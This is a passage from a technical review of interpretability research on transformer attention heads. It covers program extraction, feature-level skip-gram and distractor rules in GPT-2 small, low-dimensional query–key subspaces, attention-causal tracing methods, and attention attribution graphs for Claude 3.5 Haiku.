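Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the models rather than the method. They argue that a model that breaks down on longer inputs probably relies on heuristics and so has no short program to extract. On the algorithmic tasks, the method succeeded for exactly those main models that generalized to longer inputs, even when models of the same size differed. Restoring the original layer normalization also did little to help, since most of the failed models still needed a large share of their connections.

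But the five generalizing formal-language models without programs are a problem for this view. All five were 100 per cent accurate at every length, and extraction failed because they depend on layer normalization. One recognizes brackets nested at most three deep. Huang and colleagues extracted similar counting programs for depths of two, four and twelve, so a short program for depth three surely exists, and the trained model may well use something close to it plus a division that D-RASP cannot represent. For another of the five, theory predicts failure, because C-RASP, a related language linked to length generalization, cannot express the model's task. Its perfect score may just mean that the test was too easy.

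Training checkpoints support the same conclusion. Shortly before the end of training, the copying model was already right on 99 per cent of lists with 51 to 100 numbers and 81 per cent of longer ones, yet it could not be decompiled. The model was probably already using the induction mechanism in a form that still relied on layer normalization, since it would be surprising if the mechanism appeared only in the last few steps.

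Another difficulty is that the program has to match the model's mistakes on long inputs as well as its correct answers. Huang and colleagues therefore took six models that were nearly perfect up to length 50 and poor beyond it, and required the programs to match them only up to that length. Three of the models could then be decompiled. For the other three, the match was still close to zero once layer normalization was made linear, so erratic behaviour outside the training range explains only some of the failures.

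Generalization and successful decompilation also correspond less closely across random starts. With ten models for each of the eight tasks, two models of interleaved majority votes yielded programs although none of the ten generalized. On copying with unique pairs, all ten generalized but only seven yielded programs. A successful decompilation is good evidence that a model uses a short program, because the program comes from the model's weights and still works when everything else is removed. A failure is much weaker evidence that no such program exists, because the layer normalization, the pruning or the 90 per cent threshold could also cause it.

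### What this leaves out of language models

The method applies only to models that add a vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does. Huang and colleagues chose this design mainly because the theory of length generalization is best developed for it. They note that models with no position information are a special case of this design, and many of their programs never use the variable "pos". The design does not include rotary embeddings, which would require a different token–token table for each distance between tokens.

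In a talk on the work, Huang and colleagues said that a large language model as a whole probably has no short RASP program. In the paper, they attribute this to the variety of the training data, which include grammar and facts about the world as well as any algorithmic patterns. They think such models may still contain short programs for particular tasks, and cite induction heads as a sign of this, but have not tested the idea.

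Approximate code for a language model's attention heads is easier to produce than exact code. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) gives a language model a summary of a head's attention patterns and has it write Python programs that try to reproduce them from the text alone. Fewer than 1,000 such programs covered heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, with a median overlap of up to 70 per cent between predicted and real attention on simple stories. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by an average of 16 per cent in the best case. Because the programs do not use a head's weights, they can reproduce its attention pattern while misdescribing how the head produces it.

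## Describing the heads of GPT-2 small by word-pattern rules

Rules for a language model's heads can also come from the model's weights. Friedman and colleagues derived such rules for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They describe individual features in a head's output rather than the whole head, because one head usually does several unrelated things. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected the ten features most closely tied to each head of the same model and estimated that at least 90 per cent of the heads have multiple unrelated roles. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues look for patterns of earlier and current words that make it active or inactive.

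### From input features to an output feature

The method needs two dictionaries of features. The input features, 24,576 per layer, come from openly released autoencoders for GPT-2 small's residual stream, which *Browse these SAE Features on Neuronpedia* describes. For the output features, Friedman and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 features for each head, using the 64 numbers the head produces before W_O converts them to full width.

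Each output feature has a vector u. Its strength is the dot product of u with the head's output, or zero if the dot product is negative. Writing the residual vectors as sums of input features gives

strength(t) = max(0, Σ_i weight(t, i) Σ_k f_k(x_i) value(k)), where value(k) = u^T W_V d_k

The value score, value(k), measures how much input feature k raises or lowers the output feature when the head attends to a position where k is present. The attention weights depend on the interaction d_q^T W_QK d_k between a query feature q and a key feature k, which Friedman and colleagues call the pair's attention score. All of a head's output features share the same attention scores, but each has its own value scores.

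Kissane and colleagues had trained one autoencoder per layer on the concatenated outputs of all the layer's heads, so that it could find features that several heads produce together. In a small two-layer model, they found that several heads contributed to a feature for being inside a question that starts with "Which". Using a separate autoencoder for each head keeps the rules simpler, but each one can show only part of such a feature.

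### Skip-gram rules

A key feature k and a query feature q form a skip-gram rule if k has a positive value score and q has a positive attention score with k. Under this rule, the output feature becomes active when k appears earlier in the text and q is present at the current token. Elhage and colleagues' skip-trigrams have the same form but use single tokens instead of features.

One feature in the first layer is active at "then" in sentences such as "If that's his attitude, then". Its strongest key is "If", with a value score of 0.139, and the strongest query for that key is "then", with an attention score of 0.132. This pair accounts for most of the feature's behaviour. Another first-layer feature is active in many texts about cars. Its keys include "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck", and its queries include "sober", "cruise", "instrument" and "seat". Describing this feature takes more rules,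 but each is easy to read, and any one is enough to predict that the feature is active.

First-layer rules are readable because their input features correspond to tokens or positions. In later layers, the input features also need descriptions. Friedman and colleagues suggest building these from the rules of earlier layers, which gives longer patterns such as [a] … [b] … [c], but this leaves out what the MLPs do between layers. The right-hand side of an extracted rule also lacks a formal description. It is an output feature whose meaning a person still has to work out, rather than a word as in "[Canadian city] … speaks → English".

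### Absence rules

A key feature can also weaken an output feature by drawing attention away from the keys that support it. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule, because the output feature depends on that key feature being absent from the text. In their invented example, Montreal is a Canadian city but should not promote "English" after "speaks".

A real example is a first-layer feature that is active at "com" at the end of web addresses. Its key is "://", which has a value score of 0.119 and an attention score of 0.079 with "com". If "twitter" is also in the text, it has a higher attention score, 0.097, but its value score is close to zero, at −0.007. Friedman and colleagues call a key like "twitter" a distractor.

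For example, suppose the feature strengths multiply both attention scores by 30, giving 2.37 for "://" and 2.91 for "twitter". Suppose also that ten other tokens have a score of 0 and no effect on the output feature, and that "://" and "twitter" each have strength 1 when the head reads their values.

| | Without "twitter" | With "twitter" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to "://" | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Attention to "twitter" | – | 0.47 |
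| Contribution of "://" | 0.0615 | 0.0326 |
| Contribution of "twitter" | – | −0.0033 |
| Total | 0.0615 | 0.0293 |

The total falls by about half, and nine tenths of the fall comes from the lost attention. This loss would happen even if the value score of "twitter" were zero. The suppression comes from competition between positions in the softmax, and no entry in the head's weights meaningfully links "twitter" to a lower value of this feature.

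By itself, this would leave the feature weaker but still active. Autoencoders usually add a constant before setting negative values to zero, and a negative constant acts as a threshold. With a constant of −0.04, the feature in the example would be active without "twitter" and inactive with it. The equations of Friedman and colleagues omit this constant, so their rules can be used to identify a distractor, but not to tell whether it weakens a feature or switches it off.

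### Counting rules

The two kinds of rule above concern whether a word is present. A head that spreads its attention over many positions can also respond to how often a word appears. Suppose the first token of a text has four times the weight of each "games" before normalization and contributes nothing to the output feature. One "games" gets 1/5 of the attention, two get 2/6 between them, and four get 4/8. With a threshold of 0.3, the feature is active only if "games" appears at least twice.

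Friedman and colleagues found a feature of this kind in a first-layer head. In the four strongest texts they print, its maximum strength is 0.79 where "games" appears four times, 0.63 where it appears three times, and 0.58 and 0.51 where it appears twice. Four texts are little evidence, but in them the strength rises gradually with the count, with no clear threshold. Friedman and colleagues present counting rules as isolated examples and do not estimate how common they are.

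A count can also rise with one word and fall with another. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, had already found a feature in the second layer of GPT-2 small that is active inside square brackets and stronger in deeper nesting. Opening brackets raise its strength and closing brackets lower it. They tested it on strings such as "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", where the "3" comes after two opening brackets and one closing bracket. At the "3", the opening-bracket feature contributes 314 per cent of the nesting feature's final strength, so other contributions, mostly from the closing bracket, must cancel about two thirds of that.

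Most of this goes through one head, which attends to brackets whatever the current token is. Ge and colleagues trace this mainly to a constant in the head, not to a query feature. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) explains that GPT-2 adds constant vectors to its queries, keys and values. A constant in the query can raise the scores of certain keys at every query position. The rule equations leave these constants out, so a rule of the form [k] … [q] has no single correct entry for q in this head, because any token would do.

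### Choosing rules from 600 million pairs

With 24,576 input features, a head has about 604 million pairs of query and key features. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues reduce these to 10,000 candidates by taking the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each of those, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores.

They then rank the candidates in one of two ways. The weight-based ranking multiplies the attention score by the value score. The gradient-based ranking puts a multiplier of 1 on each pair's attention score, runs the head on a small set of texts, and measures how fast the output feature would strengthen if the multiplier rose. A pair that never occurs in those texts scores zero.

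Large weights alone do not make a rule useful, as the "If … then" feature illustrates. Its second-strongest key is "Both", paired with "én" and with two queries labelled "pos69" and "pos81". Those labels appear to stand for positions 69 and 81, in which case the two rules that use them can never apply in the 64-token texts that Friedman and colleagues used.

Choosing keys by their value scores also excludes distractors, because their value scores are negative. The resulting list contains reasons for the feature to be active but no exceptions. Friedman and colleagues search for distractors separately.

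### How well the rules fit

For each head, Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features that were active in enough of 50,000 texts. The positive examples for a feature were the texts where it was strongest, each cut off at the position where the feature peaked. The negative examples were random positions in texts where it was inactive. They chose the rules using some of these examples and tested them on the rest.

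A list of skip-gram rules predicts that the feature is active if at least one rule matches. Precision is the share of these predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of active cases that the list identifies. Adding a rule never lowers recall, but it can add false positives. The gradient-based ranking reached higher recall with fewer rules, but its precision was lower.

Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. Each rule pairs one key feature with one query feature, and each list of rules covers one output feature of one head. "Well" refers to the yes-or-no test, so a list can succeed without predicting the feature's strength.

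The test's use of random negatives also makes high precision weak evidence that a list has the right rules. In the layer whose autoencoder uses the most features, about 71 of the 24,576 input features are active on a typical token. If all features were equally common and independent of one another, 100 arbitrary rules would match only about 3 per cent of random negative positions. Recall is more informative, but the positive examples include only the strongest activations. Kissane and colleagues studied a feature for predicting "board" in a two-layer model and found that their description fitted its strong activations closely but missed many weak ones.

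The rules fit less well in higher layers, which also need more of them. People find higher layers harder to explain too. Kissane and colleagues rated 30 features per layer by hand and found a clear explanation for 97 per cent in the first layer and 63 per cent in the last, although with so few features the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 80 per cent.

### How common distractors are

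To look for an absence rule, Friedman and colleagues took the strongest key and query for each output feature and checked for a distractor, meaning another key with a higher attention score for that query and a negative value score. They report the share of features with a distractor as over a fourth in the abstract, over a third in the introduction, and a majority in the results section. The first two figures refer to the first layer, and a chart in the appendix shows the share rising with depth. The most consistent reading is that more than a third of features have a distractor in the first layer and more than half do across the whole model.

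Even so, this check is easy to pass, because any of 24,575 other input features could have a higher attention score for the query than the chosen key. If three keys score higher, and each is equally likely to have a positive or a negative value score, the chance of finding at least one distractor is 7 in 8. A high share may therefore show little more than that the best key for an output feature is seldom the one with the highest attention score for its query.

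Actual texts provide better evidence of the effect. Depending on the layer, between 5 and 25 per cent of the texts that match a feature's skip-gram rule also contain its distractor, and the feature is weaker in those texts on average. Those texts may differ in other ways, so Friedman and colleagues also added the distractor word to the start of texts that matched the rule. In the first layer, each added copy reduced the average strength further, but it stayed at around 0.3 or higher, compared with under 0.5 for the original texts. Any added word gives the head another place to attend, so only a comparison with neutral words would show how much of the fall comes from the distractor itself.

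### Why strong examples hide the exceptions

The usual way to describe a feature is to read the texts where it is strongest. For the web-address feature, those texts all contain web addresses, but none contains a Twitter address. A reader would conclude that the feature marks the ends of web addresses and would miss the exception for Twitter addresses, because the texts that would show it are not among the strongest examples.

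Testing the description on random inactive texts rarely corrects this. If one position in 1,000 is the end of a web address, and one in ten of those addresses contains "twitter", then 50 random positions have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of including such a case. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still uses this method. It bases each description on the ten sentences that activate a feature most strongly, and its test uses ten random sentences where the feature is inactive. Friedman and colleagues' evaluation has the same weakness, and they acknowledge that it favours recall over precision. Their precision figures therefore barely reflect the exceptions that their absence rules describe.

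*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a harder test, which adds up to 50 texts where the feature is inactive but a feature with a similar direction is active. This could turn up a Twitter address if some similar feature responds to it. A more direct method is to write the description as a program and search for texts that match it but don't activate the feature. Kissane and colleagues did this for the "board" feature, which is active when a word that was earlier followed by "board" appears again. They found 68 exceptions in a million tokens and checked them all by hand. Often another token was a stronger candidate for repetition. A formal rule makes this search possible because it defines what counts as an exception, which a loose verbal description leaves unclear.

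### Where the assumptions fail

Each rule names one feature at the earlier token and one at the current token, but an attention score is a sum over all pairs of active features at the two tokens. According to *Browse these SAE Features on Neuronpedia*, the average token has 12 active features at the first layer and 71 at the tenth, so a single score sums over about 150 pairs at the first layer and 5,000 at the tenth. Friedman and colleagues mention a case where the words "If" and "then" raise the attention score but their positions lower it when "If" is far back, so the head might attend elsewhere even though the rule matches.

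The extraction procedure also assumes that the features that attract a head's attention are the ones whose content it passes on, which isn't true of induction heads. Ge and colleagues traced one in GPT-2 small on a text where "WebM" appears twice. At the second "Web", the query's "Web" feature matches a feature at the first "M" that means "the previous token was Web", but the head copies that position's "M" feature instead. A search that starts from the highest value scores would find the "M" features, look for queries that attend to "M", and miss the pair of "Web" features that directs the attention. Token-level rules would do no better, since they would need a separate entry for every word that can come before "M".

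The third omission is the autoencoder's error. The input features account for 99 per cent of the variance of the residual stream at the first layer and 91 per cent at the eleventh. The missing 9 per cent could matter more than its size suggests, because a head uses only 64 directions for its queries and 64 for its keys, and the error may be large in those directions.

These problems all grow with depth, which makes the worse fit in later layers hard to interpret. Later heads could follow more complicated rules, or the dictionaries could be worse there, a possibility that Friedman and colleagues raise. The number of active features also grows partly because of how the autoencoders were trained. The penalty for using many features was the same at every layer, but the vectors get longer with depth, so the autoencoders had less pressure to be sparse in later layers.

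Friedman and colleagues suggest training autoencoders directly on queries and keys. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attempt with 1,024 features for one head, which helps carry the information that a subject is plural to the position just before the verb. For about 11 per cent of the features, removing that feature alone from the query weakened this link between the subject and the later position by more than half, so no single feature stood out as responsible. After repeating the test with 1,024 random directions, the researchers judged the features useless for studying attention and abandoned them. This result covers only one head and one dictionary. Friedman and colleagues consider it more promising to learn the input and output features together and reward dictionaries that lead to short rules.

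### Whether a hundred rules explain a feature

A list of 100 rules can be easier to understand than its length suggests if the rules share a pattern. The car feature's pairs, for example, amount to "a word for a vehicle, then a word about driving". Such lists are long because the dictionary has separate features for related words like "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck". If the 100 pairs have nothing in common, the list is closer to a small lookup table.

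The rules save no space across a whole head. At 100 rules for each of 2,048 output features, there are 204,800 rules, more than the 196,608 numbers in the head's four weight matrices. The rules may still be worth having, because a person can read one rule on its own, unlike a weight. But they omit the distractors, the constants and the strengths, so they describe the head less completely than the weights do.

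Rules drawn from the weights do have an advantage over free-form descriptions, because they at least identify a real interaction between two directions in the model. Free-form descriptions can sound convincing and still be wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

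The yes-or-no test cannot show whether that interaction matters in a given text. A stronger test would replace the head with the rules and check whether the model still works, but rules that predict only whether a feature is active do not provide the numbers needed to replace the head. The Python programs in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* do, because they output a full attention pattern. Even that test needs a comparison with deleting the heads. In GPT-2, the programs did better than deletion at every level of replacement tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced, probably because the first heads replaced mostly attended to the first token and contributed little.

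## Finding the few dimensions in which queries and keys match

An attention head may compare words along a single direction, even where a list of rules would need a separate entry for every pair of related words. Queries and keys have 64 dimensions in GPT-2 small and 128 in many larger models, and several research groups have looked for the few that determine where a head attends in a given task. Their methods don't need a dictionary of features.

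### Three dimensions in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, looked for such dimensions in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 heads. They gave it multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D, and found a small group of heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and raise that letter's logit. They call these correct letter heads.

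For 1,024 questions, they collected each head's query at the last token and its keys at the four letters. They subtracted the average query and the average key, then looked for the directions in which the remainders varied most. Three directions captured 65 to 80 per cent of the variance. When they reduced the queries and keys to these three dimensions, the heads performed as well as before.

The number is three partly because the task has four options. The keys form four clusters, one per letter, and four points span at most three dimensions once their average is subtracted. A test with six options might have needed five. Still, the result means the other 125 dimensions hardly matter for choosing among the four letters.

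Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions encode "Nth item in a list", so that a query for the second item matches the second label, whatever the label is. Changing the punctuation between the options made no real difference, which fits the guess. But when they replaced A to D with random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The new queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before but lay closer to the average. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The encoding is therefore partly general and partly specific to the letters A to D.

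They also wrote the heads as short pseudocode, in which the keys are called "item_nums" and the query "correct_item_num". They warn that these names are correct only to a first approximation, and that the code doesn't show what a head would do with labels such as 1, 2, C and D. In their view, code may be enough for a coarse account of a circuit, but a detailed account probably has to keep the linear algebra.

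### Subtracting two covariances

The Chinchilla study found the directions first and guessed their meaning afterwards. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, work the other way round and start from a property, such as "belongs to the category the prompt asks about". For each query q they pick one key k⁺ that matches the query on this property and one key k⁻ that does not, keeping everything else about the two keys the same. Over many such triples they compute two averages and subtract them:

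C⁺ = average of q (k⁺)^T,  C⁻ = average of q (k⁻)^T,  ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻

Each of these is a d_head × d_head matrix. Each entry measures how strongly one component of the query is associated with one component of the key. Lee and colleagues call the matrices covariances informally, since they do not subtract the means.

Suppose queries and keys have just two entries. The first is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for round and −1 for square. To isolate colour, pair each query with a key of the same colour and a key of the other colour, and give both keys the same shape, which happens to agree with the query's shape three times out of four. If colour and shape are independent, the tables are

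| | Colour with colour | Shape with shape | Colour with shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| C⁺ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C⁻ | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ΔC | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The shape entry is the same in both tables, so it cancels.

The last step, a singular value decomposition, splits ΔC into rank-one pieces, each of which pairs a query direction with a key direction. Lee and colleagues define the property's rank as the number of pieces needed to cover 99 per cent of the sum of ΔC's squared entries. The query directions of those pieces span the subspace that encodes the property in queries, and the key directions do the same for keys. The rank is somewhat arbitrary, because transforming queries and keys without changing any scores can still change the singular values.

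The sum of ΔC's diagonal entries is the average amount by which matching keys outscore non-matching ones before the division by √d_head, which is 2 in the example. Each piece contributes its singular value times the dot product of its query and key directions, so a piece whose two directions are perpendicular adds nothing to the sum, even if its singular value is large. A high rank therefore does not prove that the head uses all of those dimensions to attend. Lee and colleagues test their subspaces by intervening on them.

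### A test with known answers

To check the method, Lee and colleagues trained single heads on a task with a known solution. Each head receives 16 vectors, each built from two hidden variables, a label and some noise. It also receives a selector vector, built from the same hidden variables as one of the 16 but with different matrices. It has to find the matching vector and output its label. In one version, each hidden variable is a list of random signs whose length is the variable's true rank. In the other, each is a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The heads had 8 or 16 dimensions and mostly reached 99 per cent accuracy.

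The method recovered both ranks as long as they added up to no more than the head dimension. For a variable with three signs, the projected queries and keys fell on the eight corners of a cube, with queries and keys for the same signs at the same corner. Lee and colleagues then took the key the head attended to and another key, and swapped their components in the two subspaces. All the attention moved to the other position. Swapping components in random subspaces of the same size had much less effect.

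Recovery failed when the variables' ranks added up to more than the head dimension. A head with 8 dimensions cannot keep two variables of rank 6 in separate dimensions, so it stores them in superposition in its queries and keys. A coordinate of the first variable in the query then also raises the score of keys with some value of the second variable. Lee and colleagues suggest that softmax makes this tolerable, because the right position only needs the highest score. They do not know how often this superposition occurs in real models.

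### Categories and bindings in Llama

Lee and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of head in Llama 3.1-8B, whose heads have 128 dimensions, and ran the same interventions on Qwen 3-4B. The first kind, the filter head, attends to the items in a list that match a request, such as the fruits. They used 2,000 prompts and the three heads that did this most clearly. For each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries), ΔC had rank one.

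This rank is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lee and colleagues computed a separate ΔC for each category, so every query behind the fruit table is a query for fruit. If those queries are all close to one vector q, then ΔC is close to q times the difference between the average fruit key and the average other key. A table of that form has rank one however many dimensions the head uses to recognise fruit. The intervention is more informative. Exchanging the five-dimensional category part of two keys moved far more attention from an item of one category to an item of another than a random five-dimensional exchange did. Some attention did not move, so the heads also respond to something else.

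The second kind of head handles binding, or keeping track of what belongs with what. The prompts list nine objects in boxes ("the jam is in Box Z") and then ask which box holds one of them. Earlier research found that models use both the order of the pairs (the jam came second, so take the second box) and the word itself (take the box that came with "jam"). Lee and colleagues isolated order by shuffling a fixed set of objects and always asking about the same one, and they isolated the word by making copies of each prompt that asked about a different object.

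| Property | Rank out of 128 | Effect of exchanging it between two keys |
|---|---|---|
| Category, five together | 5 (1 each) | Moves part of the attention |
| Order of the pair | Usually 2 or 3 | Moves part of the attention |
| Word asked about | Usually 9 or 10 | Moves part of the attention |
| Order and word together | About 11 to 13 | Moves most of the attention |

These ranks are evidence about the heads, because the queries vary with the property. Contrasting nine places in the order could take up to eight dimensions, but the heads use two or three, so they cannot give each place its own direction. The word ranks levelled off as the researchers added more objects. About ten dimensions are enough for the task, since among nine random directions in ten dimensions, the best false match is typically a little under half as strong as the true one.

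A score can also be divided among the properties. Lee and colleagues split the query into its order part, its word part and a remainder, and take the dot product of each with the key. The three results add up to the score exactly because the remainder is included, like the error term in a feature expansion. They plot this split for one example, in which part of the score stays unexplained, but they report no average share over prompts or heads. In that example, the order part gives some score to one wrong box and the word part gives some to another. Someone looking only at the attention weights could easily miss these mistakes.

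### Candidate directions from the weights

The singular value decomposition can also be applied to the query-key form itself, which requires no choice of property. It turns the score into at most d_head terms:

score(t, i) = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_t) (v_k · x_i)

Each term is the product of the singular value σ_k, the strength of a query direction u_k in the current token's vector, and the strength of a key direction v_k in the earlier token's vector. If these directions coincided with features, each term would represent one matched pair of features.

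Singular vectors have no obvious reason to align with features, since singular vectors are always perpendicular to one another and features often aren't. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) offers an explanation from a small model that learns its features and its head together. In one run, 20 features shared 10 dimensions, and the head had to attend whenever one feature was in the query and another was in the key. After training, the strongest pair of singular vectors pointed along those two features, and both features had become perpendicular to all the others. Training the head pulls its singular vectors towards the features it uses, while the pressure to store features accurately pushes the important ones apart. The paper also proves that the alignment is exact for a single pair if the features are fixed and spread evenly in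 all directions. When a head must use more features than it has dimensions, most singular vectors still align, but the least important pairs appear to share a singular vector.

The features in real models are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested whether only a few terms of the score are large, as alignment would imply. They used indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model should complete a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". In Pythia-160M, one to four terms typically accounted for how far the attended token's score exceeded the average score of the other tokens.

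That count can understate how many terms matter, because it includes only the smallest set of terms whose sum reaches the total. If the terms are 5, 4, −3 and −4, the total is 2, and the first term alone reaches it even though all four matter. But a second measure, based on the size of every term, also showed that the scores became concentrated in fewer terms during training. The concentration disappeared when the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random. The largest terms often had some of the smallest singular values, so the strongest directions in a head's weights need not be the ones it uses on a given text. This is consistent with O'Desky's finding that query-key forms as a whole are far from low rank.

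### From directions to causes

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, used these directions to trace why a head attended to a token. Their method, ACC, looks for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written to that subspace. It replaces softmax with a linear stand-in called relative attention, the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. Some of the signals it found make heads attend to a token with little content, usually the first. In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella call these control signals.

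Using relative attention as a stand-in makes the explanations too long. Suppose a prompt has 15 tokens, with scores of 5 for the attended token, 4.5 for a rival and 0 for the rest. The relative attention is about 4.7, and ACC searches for signals that add up to all of it. But lowering the top score by only 2 cuts that token's attention from 0.59 to 0.16, because the rival then gets most of the attention.

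A later version, ACC++, works with softmax directly. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, describe how it deals with one head attending to one token:

1. It splits the current token's vector into what each earlier head and MLP wrote, plus the embedding.
2. It projects each of these outputs onto each query direction u_k. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. For a head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small, there are about 7,500.
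3. It ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight. To do so, it scales all the scores up from zero in 64 steps and adds up each candidate's effect along the way.
4. It removes candidates from the top of the ranking until the weight falls below a threshold, usually 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head can attend to. The removed candidates are the explanation.

The same procedure with the key directions v_k finds the signals on the key side. ACC++ then repeats the search for each earlier head it has identified, building a graph for the whole prompt from a single run of the model. It stops at MLPs, because it cannot trace what made an MLP produce its output. It also stops removing signals once the weight is low enough, so its explanation of why the head attended noticeably to a token may omit part of the score. In the example above, it could omit more than half of the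 token's advantage.

Most of the signals ACC++ finds lie along a single direction. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from the texts where it was strongest. A second prompt tested whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. The table gives their results for indirect object identification, where an edge is a signal from one component to another.

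| Model | Edges per prompt, ACC | Edges per prompt, ACC++ | Signals that passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The shorter graphs agreed with published circuits for the task about as well as the longer ones. Removing the signals also changed the models' answers much more than removing random ones. The share with a usable description is lowest in the largest model, possibly in part because of rotary embeddings. To use one matrix at every distance, ACC++ rotates the token vectors instead of the query-key form. The scores stay the same, but a singular direction corresponds to a different residual direction at each position. GPT-2 small has no rotary embeddings, but the three models also differ in many other ways.

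A head can also use different dimensions for prompts that seem to pose the same problem. In GPT-2 small, one well-known head attends to the name that should come next. For "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair", and the head uses this signal to find the name. If the right name comes first, this would not work, and the head relies on vaguer signals about parallel structure. In the two cases, the signals it receives at the last token point in partly opposite directions. In Pythia-160M, the graphs depended more on the wording of the prompt than on the order of the names. The multilingual model mGPT used many of the same heads but partly different signals for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions.

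### Who chooses the property

Lee and colleagues object that their own method lets the researcher define the feature by choosing the pairs of keys. In their test task, they set up the contrast so that a hidden variable with three independent signs counted as one feature of rank three. The subspace was correct, but when there was enough room, the trained head matched each sign separately instead of treating the three as one feature.

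A contrast also cannot reveal a property that nobody thought to test. The binding research that Lee and colleagues review describes a third mechanism, in which the model has already computed the answer and attends directly to that box. They built no contrast for it, so such a signal would end up in the unexplained part of the score. A contrast can also capture too much, because it picks up anything that accompanies the chosen property. If the fruit words in the prompts were also shorter than the others, the fruit direction would partly encode length, and exchanging it between keys would exchange length information too. The order experiment controls for this better, since the same objects appear in every place and the interventions use objects that had not been asked about before.

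ACC++ avoids the choice because it considers every singular direction of the head. But it works only if the directions line up with features, and they cannot all do so if a head has more features than dimensions. The meaning of each signal also has to be worked out separately. Many of the signals failed a fairly easy test, which can miss exceptions, like the test for the GPT-2 small rules.

Lee and colleagues see a decomposition without human labels as the natural next step and expect two difficulties. Features may need different numbers of dimensions, so a method that looks only for single directions would split some of them. Two components may also make a head attend to the same token, in which case the head's behaviour doesn't show how they differ. Such a method might also have to look at more than one head at a time, because *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) finds that the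 units of attention computation it extracts usually span several heads.

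## Explaining single attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A dictionary of features can supply candidate properties, so researchers don't have to choose one in advance. Kamath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic took this approach with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company released in 2024. For a given prompt, they list the pairs of features that led a head to attend from one token to another. They then change some of those features and see whether the model's answer changes.

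### Why earlier graphs left attention out

The method builds on attribution graphs, which *Circuit Tracing* describes. An attribution graph shows how a model produced its next token on one prompt. Most of its nodes are features at particular positions, and each edge gives the influence of one feature on a later one. Researchers build the graph using a replacement model, in which transcoders substitute for the MLPs. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing the input.

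Researchers keep the attention heads in place, record their attention weights on the prompt, and hold those weights fixed. This makes each head linear, as Elhage and colleagues had pointed out, so the influences on a feature add up, but the graph doesn't explain the attention weights. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The older kind of graph has a strong edge from the "Sally" features at the first "Sally" to the output "Sally". It shows that the model copied the name, but not which heads copied it or why they attended to "Sally" rather than another word. According to Kamath and colleagues, this missing information is the crux of the computation on many prompts, and the graphs are useless without it.

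### Which heads carry an edge

Their first addition is to divide each edge among the heads that carry it. Take a feature s at position i and a feature r at position t, one layer later. With f for the features' strengths and d for their directions, the contribution of head h to the edge is its head loading:

loading_h = weight_h(t, i) × f_s f_r (d_r^T W_OV d_s)

where W_OV is the output-value map of head h. For example, let both features have strength 1. Head 1 gives position i a weight of 0.8, and its bracket is 0.5. Head 2 gives it a weight of 0.1, and its bracket is 2. The loadings are 0.4 and 0.2, so head 1 carries most of the edge, although head 2 would carry four times as much as head 1 if both attended equally.

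This calculation works only between neighbouring layers. In the older graphs, a feature can influence another many layers later through a chain of heads. At each layer, the signal passes through one head or bypasses them all, so with 12 heads per layer there are 13 options. This gives 2,197 routes between features three layers apart, and about 23 trillion between features 12 layers apart.

Kamath and colleagues avoid the long routes through chains of heads by inserting features at every layer, which they call checkpointing. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of each layer and draw edges only from one layer to the next. Several heads in the same layer can still contribute to the same edge.

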